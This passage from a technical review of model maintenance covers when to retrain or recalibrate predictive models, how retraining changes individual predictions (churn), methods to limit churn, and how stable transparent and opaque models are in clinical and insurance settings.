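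A model is not worth retraining if it will be replaced too soon for the gain to justify the change. Under steady drift, retraining once, halfway through the remaining $T$ months, saves about $dT^2/4$. If the lender plans to replace its model in six months, that comes to 0.018, half the saving needed to justify retraining. Zanotti's sales models also had little need for retraining, because they lost so little accuracy without it. Retraining can even make a model worse if there are too few recent events, as happened when the lung-transplant model was refitted on one quarter of data.

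In such cases recalibration may still be worthwhile. If it costs a fifth as much as retraining and repairs the same loss, the best interval under the square-root rule falls from six months to 2.7. An owner can therefore recalibrate often and retrain rarely. The owner can also check the model on a fixed schedule and use the results to decide whether to update it, as with Northwell's COVID-19 models.

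## How retraining changes individual predictions, and how to limit it

Retraining can change a model's predictions for many people while its overall accuracy stays almost the same. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of cases and its retrained version misclassifies 9%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that churn, the share of cases whose predicted class changes, could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The table gives counts for 10,000 patients.

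| | Fewest changes | Unrelated errors | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors that the new version corrects | 100 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Cases that only the new version gets wrong | 0 | 810 | 900 |
| Patients whose predicted class changes | 100 | 1,720 | 1,900 |

The second row shows negative flips, which can reach 9% of all patients. In the last column, the two versions are never wrong about the same patient, so the more accurate model makes 900 mistakes that staff have not seen before. Successive versions usually share much of their training data and many of their errors, so real updates tend to fall between the first two columns.

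With two classes, every change is either a correction or a new error. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates of the old and new versions and $N$ is the share of negative flips, churn is

$$C = (e_1 - e_2) + 2N$$

An owner who finds that 5% of patients change class can therefore work out that $N$ is 2%, which means 300 corrections and 200 new errors among 10,000 patients. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) calls gains and losses that cancel out "unnecessary churn". Here, unnecessary churn makes up four of the five percentage points.

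### Where the changes come from

Some changes in predictions are intended. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk exceeds 10%, and the outcome then becomes half as common. The earlier intercept correction, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.474, would remove the alert from every patient whose old risk was between 10% and 19%. All the changes go in one direction, and the model's owner can explain them to staff in a sentence. A refit can also reorder patients, so that some gain an alert while others with similar records lose one.

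Refitting changes predictions even when there is no shift. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained neural networks on income, credit and mortgage datasets, and compared a network trained on a random 95% of the cases with one trained on all of them. The predicted class changed for 2.8% of people in the income data, 2.9% in the credit data and 0.7% in the much larger mortgage data. When the first network was trained on only half the cases, this churn was 5.8%, 5.0% and 4.2%. The AUC was about 0.89 throughout. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, churn of 2.9% means that 290 of them get a different prediction.

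Retraining can change individual predictions because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Income and house value, for example, carry overlapping information about a borrower. One model may rely mainly on income and another on house value, and the two will agree about most applicants but not about someone with a high income and a cheap house. The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose performance is within a fixed margin of the best model's. A few new cases can change which model in the set fits best.

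The search for hyperparameters has a similar effect. Analysts usually choose these settings, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty, by trying many combinations on validation data. If two combinations have AUCs of 0.801 and 0.800, next quarter's data may reverse their order. The owner then deploys a model with a different structure for a gain too small to matter.

Training a neural network adds further randomness. It starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, and many networks also switch off randomly chosen units during training. The hardware contributes too, because parallel tasks finish in an unpredictable order. An analyst can make most of the process repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. But another seed would have given different predictions, and there is usually no reason to prefer one seed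 over another.

Most of the people affected are near the decision threshold. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two training runs are less likely to classify a case differently if both give confident predictions or if their probabilities are close together. Churn doesn't measure the size of a change. With an alert threshold of 10%, a move from 9.8% to 10.3% counts as a change, but a move from 30% to 60% does not. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates should therefore also track how far they move.

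### Ten training runs on the same hospital records

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues at Google and Stanford measured the effect of the seed alone in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022). They used the records of 1.58 million Stanford patients to predict emergency admissions within 30 days and admissions for three particular conditions. For each task, they trained a neural network ten times on the same data with the same settings but a different seed each time. They did the same with logistic regression, using a training method that also takes cases in random order.

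Overall performance was stable from run to run, but the patients with the highest predicted risks differed. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues simulated a care manager who could contact only the highest-risk patients each month, and compared the lists from different runs. They measured overlap as the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 100 that share 80 patients score 80/120, or 0.67. Logistic regression gave more consistent lists than the neural network for every task and every list length. Short lists overlapped least, so the seed matters most in a hospital that can contact only a few patients.

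The study also compared the full rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. The share of patient pairs that two runs order differently is roughly $(1-\tau)/2$, which would be 50% for random rankings. The study's values of $\tau$ give the following figures.

| Reason for admission | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Chronic lung disease | 3.7% | 2.3% |
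| Diabetes | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| Heart failure | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The diabetes network was by far the least stable. Its development data had only 701 positive cases among five million predictions, which probably allowed many different solutions. Scarcity can't fully explain the instability, since lung disease was almost as rare and the network was the more consistent of the two models there.

The seed also affected which groups received help. Across the ten runs, the gender mix on a list of 30 patients varied by 10 percentage points, or three patients, and the share of white patients varied by about as much.

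### How updates affect the people who use a model

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has worked for a year with a model that predicts hospital readmissions. The model is right for 95% of patients, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right for 98% of patients but makes its errors among the elderly. Unless someone tells the doctor about the change, some elderly patients will get the wrong care.

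Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in a game where online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pass an object to a perfect solver, for no gain or loss. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

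After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the update created no new errors, and the AI now failed only on, say, small blue squares. This group earned more than workers whose AI was not updated. For another group, the AI began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than those who kept the less accurate AI, because they had to learn its errors again.

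The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knows exactly when the AI is wrong earns 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Accepting one new error in every 80 objects costs 0.2 cents per object, which cancels the gain. If the penalty for mistakes had been smaller, the same update might have raised earnings. The workers also had no way to judge an object for themselves, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and may catch some of the new errors.

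Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They replaced logistic regressions trained on 200 cases with ones trained on 5,000. The AUC rose in all three of their datasets, but the compatibility score was only 0.72 for predicting reoffending, 0.66 for credit risk and 0.40 for deaths in hospital.

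A score of 0.40 can occur without a loss of accuracy only if the old version was right for at most 63% of cases, so these examples are very unlike an established hospital model. If the old version is right for 90% of cases and the new one is at least as accurate, the score cannot fall below 0.89. A good model with a high score can therefore still make many new errors, so the number of negative flips is more informative.

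People may also fail to notice that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify subjects of photographs from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model listed possible matches, and the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and a much better one from 2021. After each photograph except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not.

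Participants found 63% of the true matches that the new model listed, compared with 56% for the old one. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as a minimal improvement, but these percentages leave out matches that the models failed to list. In their separate benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of the true matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the figures suggests that participants found very roughly 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old, so they did get much of the benefit of the better model. Eight photographs were also too few for participants to form habits that an update could disrupt.

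In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and using both together for 19. One user found a matching face that the old model had ranked second but the new model had not listed at all. This was a negative flip, even though the new model was better overall.

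An owner also can't count on users to lose trust when they should. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update made the system worse. It also cites a separate study in which a simple notice of an update helped restore trust after failures. But the doctor in the readmission example would not have known from a notice alone to check elderly patients. Describing the kinds of cases whose predictions changed most would be more useful than reporting the new overall accuracy.

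### Ways to reduce churn

One approach is to penalise new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the usual loss $L$ that applies only to cases the old version $h_1$ classified correctly:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y] \cdot L$$

This is the same as giving those cases a weight of $1+\lambda_c$, so with $\lambda_c = 1$ they count double. Most training software accepts case weights, so the method is easy to use. In tests with logistic regression, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it substantially. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes a larger penalty for errors on the cases a particular user tends to see, to try to protect that user's habits with less loss of accuracy.

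The method distorts the probabilities from risk models because its weights depend on the outcome. If the old version predicted "no event" for a group of patients whose true risk is 30%, then with $\lambda_c = 1$ those without the event count double, and a flexible model learns a risk of $0.3/(0.3+1.4)$, or 18%. Where the old version predicted an event and the true risk is 70%, the new version learns 82%. The predictions become too extreme, and the owner has to recalibrate them.

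Distillation avoids this distortion if the old version was well calibrated. Instead of learning only from the recorded outcome $y$, the new version learns from a mixture of the outcome and the old version's prediction $g(x)$:

$$\text{target} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$$

If a patient had the event, the old version predicted a risk of 30% and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the target is 0.72 instead of 1. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, show that this leads to the same solution as minimising the prediction loss under a limit on the average difference between old and new predictions. For standard loss functions, the best possible model under that limit is

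$$h^*(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true risk. A stricter limit on churn means a smaller $\lambda$ and predictions closer to the old ones.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 cases, retrained them with 1,000 more, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as training from scratch. The table gives the percentage churn for four of the datasets.

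| Dataset | From scratch | Warm start | Co-distillation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.3 | none as accurate | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Bank marketing | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Phishing websites | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Electricity prices | 18.2 | 17.5 | 14.9 | 9.0 |

A warm start begins training from the old version's weights instead of random ones. It limited changes in predictions only a little, and it reduced accuracy on the income data. Co-distillation trains two networks at the same time, each partly to match the other's predictions.

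Distillation had the lowest churn in all four, but the conditions suited it because the new cases came from the same population as the old ones, so much of the difference between versions was noise. Jiang and colleagues also chose the settings by their results on the test data, which makes all the tuned methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Low churn also doesn't always mean success. On a dataset of brain recordings, distillation cut churn from 48% to 2%. Two models guessing at random between two classes disagree about half the time, so the networks trained from scratch had probably learned very little, and a copy of the old version could easily match them.

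Averaging an ensemble of networks trained with different seeds divides the random differences between versions by roughly the square root of the number of networks, or about 3.2 for ten networks. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues got close to this for emergency admissions, where averaging ten networks cut the share of patient pairs that two versions ranked in opposite orders from 3.4% to 1.0%, lower than for logistic regression. The AUC stayed at 0.911, and the variation in the gender mix of the 30-patient list halved.

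This method requires training, storing and running ten networks. Co-distillation is a less demanding alternative because the owner needs to run only one of the networks. The 2018 paper *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* reports that co-distillation reduced the differences between retrained models by 35% on online advertising data, about as much as averaging two networks did. Jiang and colleagues later tested the paper's method.

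Averaging removes random changes and keeps those that the data support, because it does not pull the new version towards the old one. It is therefore safer than distillation when a shift may have occurred. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, instead keep the old version running and combine its predictions with the new version's. They report less churn than with existing methods, and less computation than an ensemble needs. But the old version's faults can still affect decisions, and the owner has to maintain the inputs for both versions.

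### Choosing a slowly changing sequence of models

Bertsimas and colleagues plan a whole sequence of models instead of comparing each new version only with the last. The data arrive in $B$ batches, and $D_b$ contains everything up to batch $b$. The method chooses one model $f_b$ for each batch so as to solve

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_B} \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b, f_{b+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f_b, D_b) \le (1+\alpha)\min_f L(f, D_b) \ \text{ for every } b$$

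Here $L$ is the prediction loss and $d$ is the distance between two models. The tolerance $\alpha$ limits how much accuracy the owner gives up, so with $\alpha = 0.02$ each model's loss can be at most 2% above the best achievable.

The way to measure the distance depends on the type of model. For regressions, it is the sum of squared differences between coefficients. For decision trees, it comes from matching each path in one tree with a similar path in the other. For neural networks, it comes from comparing numbers that summarise how strongly each layer stretches its inputs. For any type of model, an owner can also compare how important each input is to the two models.

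An exact solution is out of reach for many kinds of model, so Bertsimas and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. For each batch, train a set of candidate models on resampled versions of the data.
2. Discard candidates whose loss exceeds the tolerance.
3. Connect each remaining candidate to every candidate in the next batch, and use the distance between the two models as the length of the connection.
4. Find the shortest path from the first batch to the last, which a standard algorithm does quickly.
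5. Deploy the last model on the path.

Suppose each model has a single coefficient and there are two candidates per batch.

| Batch | Best candidate (loss) | Alternative (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.200) | 0.40 (0.203) |
| 2 | 0.20 (0.190) | 0.44 (0.191) |
| 3 | 0.60 (0.180) | 0.42 (0.181) |

An analyst who always picks the best candidate moves the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.20 and then to 0.60, for a total squared distance of 0.25. With a tolerance of 2%, all six candidates qualify, and the shortest path goes from 0.40 to 0.44 to 0.42, for a total of 0.002. With a tolerance of 1%, the alternative in the first batch no longer qualifies, so the path starts at 0.50 and the total rises to 0.004.

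When a new batch arrives, the owner recomputes the whole sequence and deploys its last model. The formula does not directly limit how far this model can be from the one in use. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, if the old and new sequences start from the same model, this distance cannot exceed the sum of the distances between consecutive models in both sequences. But the proof assumes that the distance between two models is never greater than the total distance through a third, which is not true of the squared distances they use for regressions. In their test with boosted trees, successive deployed models would have differed by 12% less, on average over ten updates, than if the owner had always picked the best candidate. The first update, however, changed the model more.

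The main experiments used hospital records, school yearbook photographs and news headlines. The table gives the average reduction in distance between successive models, then the average loss of accuracy on later data. Both are measured against always picking the best candidate. A negative loss means accuracy improved.

| Model type | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
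| Logistic regression | 26%, 0.5% | 31%, 0.5% | 34%, 0.6% | 34%, 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 21%, 0.6% | 26%, 1.1% | 29%, 1.6% | 29%, 1.6% |
| Boosted trees | 14%, 0.0% | 14%, 0.1% | 14%, 0.1% | 14%, 0.1% |
| Neural network | 29%, 0.7% | 35%, −1.1% | 43%, 0.3% | 47%, 4.1% |
| Average | 22%, 0.4% | 27%, 0.2% | 30%, 0.6% | 31%, 1.9% |

Bertsimas and colleagues summarise this as 30% more stability for 2% less predictive power, but a tolerance of 0.05 already gave a 30% gain for a loss of only 0.6%. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 added less than one percentage point of stability and tripled the loss. Most of the extra loss came from the hospital neural network, whose accuracy fell by 15%. Without it, the average loss at the loosest tolerance would have been 0.7%.

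That network's results also contradict the paper's statement that the realised loss was always well below the tolerance. The loss exceeded the tolerance in four of the 48 comparisons. The tolerance applies to validation data, so it does not guarantee accuracy on later cases, and an owner still needs to test the chosen model.

The hospital experiment used records of 168,815 patients at a Connecticut hospital system from January 2018 to May 2022. The models predict whether a patient will die in hospital or leave for hospice care. The hospital uses boosted trees and retrains them every six months. At the tightest tolerance, the method made successive boosted-tree models 23% more similar with no loss of AUC. It made successive logistic regression models 47% more similar, with a 0.5% loss of AUC.

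The size of the gain depends on the distance measure. Bertsimas and colleagues chose the boosted trees to keep one measure of input importance steady. When they checked the same models with another measure, SHAP values, the average change between successive models was only 6% smaller than without the method. Neither figure measures how many patients' predicted class changed, which matters more to a doctor than the distance between models.

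Bertsimas and colleagues also found no obvious shift in the hospital data, although the period includes the first two years of the pandemic. If little had changed, the best models for successive batches differed mostly through noise, and removing that noise should barely reduce accuracy. The yearbook photographs are a harder test because they span eight decades of changing fashions. The average stability gain on the photographs at the tightest tolerance was 17%, about half the gain on the hospital data, and the accuracy loss was still only 0.3%. So the method can work under some gradual change, but the hospital result is weak evidence about how it would perform after a sudden shift.

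### When stability preserves an error

Distillation preserves part of the old model's errors. In the earlier sepsis example, the true risk for patients with a fever fell from 20% to 10%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best distilled model predicts 14% after the first update and 11.6% after the second. With yearly retraining, the model would therefore still overestimate these patients' risk more than a year after the first correction.

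Under steady drift, the model never catches up. If the true risk rises by $d$ between updates, the gap left just after each update settles at

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,d$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a rise of 3 percentage points between updates, the newest version is already 2 points too low when it goes live.

The tolerance in Bertsimas and colleagues' method should prevent this by excluding models that no longer fit, but the formula measures loss on all the data to date, so old cases can outweigh new ones. Suppose there are nine old batches and one new one, all the same size, and the old model's loss on the new batch is 30% above the best achievable. If the model still fits the old batches well, its overall loss is only about 3% too high, which is within a 5% tolerance. In the experiments, Bertsimas and colleagues validated each model on the batch after its training data, which makes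 a recent shift easier to detect. Even then, an average can hide harm to a small group, since a 2% tolerance allows the loss to double among 2% of patients.

An owner can get some idea of which changes are noise by retraining the current model several times on its original data with different seeds. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that such copies already disagreed on 73 to 85% of the cases that later changed class when the network received 5% more data. For the larger update, the share was 47 to 68%. If equally accurate copies disagree on a case, there is little evidence against keeping the old prediction. If all the copies agreed on a case, a change is more likely to reflect something in the new data, though some of these changes occurred in the experiments without any shift. The owner should examine changes of this second kind before suppressing them, and should let a group's predictions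 change if recent outcomes confirm that the old version was wrong about that group.

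## Opaque and transparent models under repeated retraining

When a transparent model is updated, its owner can see the change in its weights or curves, but the owner of an opaque model has to work out why predictions have changed. Critics therefore argue that hospitals, courts and lenders should not use opaque models for serious decisions. The evidence on retraining partly supports this argument, because a harmful change in an opaque model is harder to notice and repair, although opaque models do not consistently change their predictions more than flexible transparent ones do.

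### What a reviewer can see and repair

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate model. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produces readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

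The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma effect, and they knew of ways to correct it. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had got wrong. For example, it might have underestimated the risk to pregnant women if they had also received unusually intensive care. The logistic regression had learned the asthma effect too, but the researchers could simply change the weight.

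Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its graphs showed the asthma effect again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce the risk. Caruana's 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain effect too. Nobody had noticed because the readable rules did not include it.

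The graphs can also help reviewers anticipate problems. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If the hospitals began to enter normal rates, most new patients would fall in that range, where no data supported the curve. A reviewer who had seen the graph could prevent this by converting normal rates to zero.

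Retraining can undo a repair, because as long as asthmatics keep going to intensive care, new records will contain the same pattern and the next version will learn it again. The owner of an additive model can quickly reapply the edit. Dropping the asthma input before retraining is less reliable, because related inputs such as wheezing can take over part of its effect.

### Whether testing can replace inspection

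Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that owners should use interpretable models from the start. The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation, often a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Rudin objects that if the explanation matches the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. It may also rely on different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS may depend only on inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

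Retraining adds a difficulty because the owner has to compare explanations of two versions of the model. One popular method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs by comparing the case with a background sample of other cases. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) applied SHAP to deep learning models of intensive-care patients. The variance of the SHAP values for age was about 14 times as high with background samples of 100 patients as with samples of 1,000. An owner who draws a new small sample for each version may therefore see changes in the explanation that come from the sample, not the model. Using one large sample for both versions reduces the problem.

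Ordinary performance testing, which defenders of opaque models can argue makes understanding the model unnecessary, would not have caught the asthma error. The test patients had received the same intensive care, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk would have scored well. A better test is to switch the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a set of patients and see whether the predicted risk falls. Software can repeat this for all 46 inputs after every retraining. This would probably have exposed the asthma effect in the neural network, though it could still miss an effect confined to an unusual combination of inputs.

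Inspection can also miss errors. In the earlier example where fever came to signal less danger, the model's weight for fever would still look sensible after the change, and only new outcomes could reveal the error. Inspection also takes a lot of work. The additive pneumonia model has 56 terms, so an owner who retrained it monthly would have to check 672 graphs a year. Reviewers need a way to find the terms that changed most.

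### Measuring change in car-insurance models

Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a measure that can do this. It applies to any model whose prediction comes from a sum of separate terms:

$$\hat F(x) = g^{-1}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\Big)$$

Each $f_j$ is a shape function, the line or curve that gives one input's contribution, and each $f_{jk}$ gives the contribution of a pair of inputs. In the insurance models, $g$ is the logarithm, so the terms add up to the log of the prediction. For $n$ policyholders, the mean squared shape function distance (MSS) between the old and new versions is

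$$\text{MSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_j \big(f_j^{new}(x_{ij})-f_j^{old}(x_{ij})\big)^2 + \sum_{j<k}\big(f_{jk}^{new}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-f_{jk}^{old}(x_{ij},x_{ik})\big)^2\Big]$$

Because the change is a sum over terms, a reviewer can rank the terms by contribution and start with the largest. In one of the models, a few numerical inputs, including vehicle age and latitude, accounted for much of the change, mainly in ranges with few policyholders. Most of the pairs of inputs that contributed heavily appeared in only one of the two versions.

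A large MSS does not always mean that predictions changed. Suppose a fifth of policyholders are young people with old cars, and nobody else is young or has an old car. An update adds 0.1 to the contribution of being young and subtracts 0.1 from that of having an old car. The MSS is $0.2 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.004$, but every prediction stays the same. Côté and Côté therefore also measure the average relative change in predictions, which they call the mean relative dislocation:

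$$\text{MRD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat F^{new}(x_i)-\hat F^{old}(x_i)}{\hat F^{old}(x_i)}\right|$$

They used three public datasets: norauto (about 184,000 policyholders and 4 inputs), beMTPL97 (about 163,000 policyholders and 11 inputs) and pg15training (about 100,000 policyholders and 13 inputs). For each dataset, they predicted how often policyholders claim, the average cost of a claim, and the total cost over the period of cover.

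Three of the four model types are transparent. The generalised linear model (GLM) is the insurance industry's traditional choice and gives each numerical input a straight-line effect. The generalised additive model (GAM) uses smooth curves instead. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each input's effect from many small decision trees and also selects pairs of inputs to model jointly. The opaque model is XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

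To simulate an update, Côté and Côté trained each model on a random 70% of the dataset, then retrained it on the whole dataset. They also chose new hyperparameters for the EBM and XGBoost. The table gives the average change in predictions on beMTPL97, the dataset they analyse most closely. The last two rows show the effect of sequential modelling, a way of limiting these changes.

| Model | Claim frequency | Cost per claim | Total cost |
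|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| GAM | 3.2% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| EBM | 6.1% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| XGBoost | 7.5% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| EBM, sequential | 2.4% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| XGBoost, sequential | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.7% |

With ordinary retraining, the GLM's predictions changed least for all three outcomes. XGBoost had the worst average rank, which is why Côté and Côté say it came last for predictive stability. But the EBM's average change was slightly larger than XGBoost's (8.1% against 7.5%) because its predictions of total cost changed so much. Across all three datasets, the EBM's predictions changed more than XGBoost's in five of the nine comparisons. So instability seems to come more from a model's flexibility than from its opacity.

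The comparison also depends on tuning. For claim frequency on beMTPL97, hyperparameter search chose a tree depth of three for the old XGBoost model and five for the new one. Keeping the old settings reduced the change from 7.5% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy. The EBM changed by 5.2% when its settings were also fixed, so XGBoost became the more stable model.

Côté and Côté conclude that EBMs offer a compromise between stability and performance. They measured performance by deviance, which is lower when a model fits better. The EBM had a lower deviance than XGBoost in five of the nine comparisons. Its results against the GLM varied. For claim frequency, its deviance was 3.3% lower than the GLM's on pg15training, 0.5% lower on beMTPL97 and 2.9% higher on norauto, where no model did better than the plain GLM.

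### Fitting the new model on top of the old one

Boosting normally starts from one constant prediction for everyone. In sequential modelling, it starts from the old version's predictions instead:

$$\ln \hat F^{new}(x) = \ln \hat F^{old}(x) + \Delta(x)$$

The new trees learn only the correction $\Delta$. Boosting stops after a limited number of small steps, so the result stays closer to where it started. The method did not change the GLM's predictions, because a GLM reaches the same best fit from any starting point.

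Across the datasets and outcomes, sequential modelling reduced the change in predictions by 31% to 88% for the EBM and XGBoost. With this method, the EBM's predictions changed less than the GLM's in seven of nine comparisons, and XGBoost's did in eight. The method also suits transparent models because the sum of two additive models is additive. The EBM therefore stays readable after an update, and a reviewer can plot $\Delta$ to see what the update did.

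The deviance rose by less than 1% in 15 of the 18 cases, fell slightly in two, and rose by 2.2% in the other, the EBM's prediction of total cost on beMTPL97. There the EBM had been level with the GLM and was now clearly worse, so an insurer might as well have used the GLM. Even the smaller increases may matter, because the differences between models are also small. For claim frequency on the same dataset, only 0.8% separates the GLM from XGBoost.

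The lack of any shift in the data is a more serious limitation. The datasets have no dates, so the old and new records came from the same population, and most of the change in predictions was noise that an owner would want to remove. After a real shift, some predictions need to change. Starting from the old version might delay that correction, as distillation does, but Côté and Côté did not test this.

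### Why other researchers call XGBoost stable

Bertsimas and colleagues describe XGBoost as "known to be more stable" than regressions, single decision trees and neural networks, but they cite no evidence. In their experiments, their method for slowing change helped XGBoost least, which could mean that it was already stable. However, they measured the distance between successive models differently for each type of model, so the percentages cannot show which type changed least.

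Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained pairs of models on different resamples of the same synthetic data and measured the distance between the models in each pair in three ways. They did not include XGBoost.

| Model | Distance in structure | Distance in input importance | Distance in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.021 | 0.378 | 0.081 |
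| Decision tree | 0.083 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Neural network | 1.047 | 0.062 | 0.153 |

Logistic regression looks the most stable when stability is measured by structure or predictions, and the neural network looks the most stable when it is measured by input importance. For XGBoost, Bertsimas and colleagues used input importance, which summarises how much each input contributes across all the trees. If the old version raises the predicted cost for cars over ten years old and the new version raises it only for cars over twelve, vehicle age may be equally important in both, yet every owner of an eleven-year-old car gets a different price. The mean relative dislocation would reflect this change, but the importance distance might not.

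Tuning may also matter, since Bertsimas and colleagues kept XGBoost's settings fixed, whereas Côté and Côté chose them again at each update. Both results can therefore be correct. For a customer or patient, the relevant distance is the distance in predictions.

### Which models stay accurate for longer

Stability between versions differs from how well a model holds up without retraining. In the veterans' kidney-injury study, the random forest and the neural network kept their calibration better than the regression models did, but newer evidence is inconclusive.

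Issa, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, tested models that predict death within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery. They had developed the models on American patients from 2011 to 2017 and applied them without refitting to 47,276 patients from 2018 to 2020. The table shows the versions with the most inputs.

| Model | Original AUC | AUC in 2018–2020 |
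|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, before surgery | 0.742 | 0.756 |
| Boosted trees, before surgery | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| Logistic regression, after surgery | 0.813 | 0.829 |
| Boosted trees, after surgery | 0.885 | 0.865 |

The boosted trees stayed ahead, but their lead fell from 0.050 to 0.016 before surgery and from 0.072 to 0.036 after it. A comparison on the original data alone would have overstated the long-term benefit of the opaque models. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because the original estimates for the boosted trees were imprecise.

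Issa and colleagues found that an opaque model, a boosted model with fifteen inputs, was better calibrated than a logistic regression with ten. Both were for use before surgery. They estimated that a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4.6% with the boosted model and 3.5% with the regression. The two models had different inputs, so the type of model may not explain the difference.

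An opaque model can also stay accurate for years. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a separate boosted-tree model on each year's admissions to Hong Kong hospitals from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, 0.881.

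Some simple models have become noticeably less accurate over time. In *Automated classification of clinical diagnoses in electronic health records using transformer*, the accuracy of a logistic regression on British data fell from 71.2% for 2006–2010 to 65.3% for 2016–2020. The paper attributes the drop to the model's simplicity, but accuracy also depends on how common each diagnosis is, so the drop alone doesn't show that simplicity caused it.

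Tests on outside patients give equally mixed results for calibration. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of about 8,500 dialysis patients in which the calibration slope was 1.57 for logistic regression and 1.15 for boosted trees. In a Colombian study of emergency visits, a penalised logistic regression had a slope of 12.2, against 1.2 for XGBoost. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, although the review calls slopes this high overestimation. Heavy penalties can cause such slopes, so the Colombian result may reflect how the researchers fitted the regression more than its simplicity.

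A model can also appear stable because it was inaccurate from the start. *TimeSynth* (2026), which tests forecasting models on artificial time series, calls linear models "deceptively stable" under shift. Their timing errors were already large without shift, so they had little accuracy to lose. Owners should therefore compare models' accuracy on later cases, not only how much accuracy they lost.

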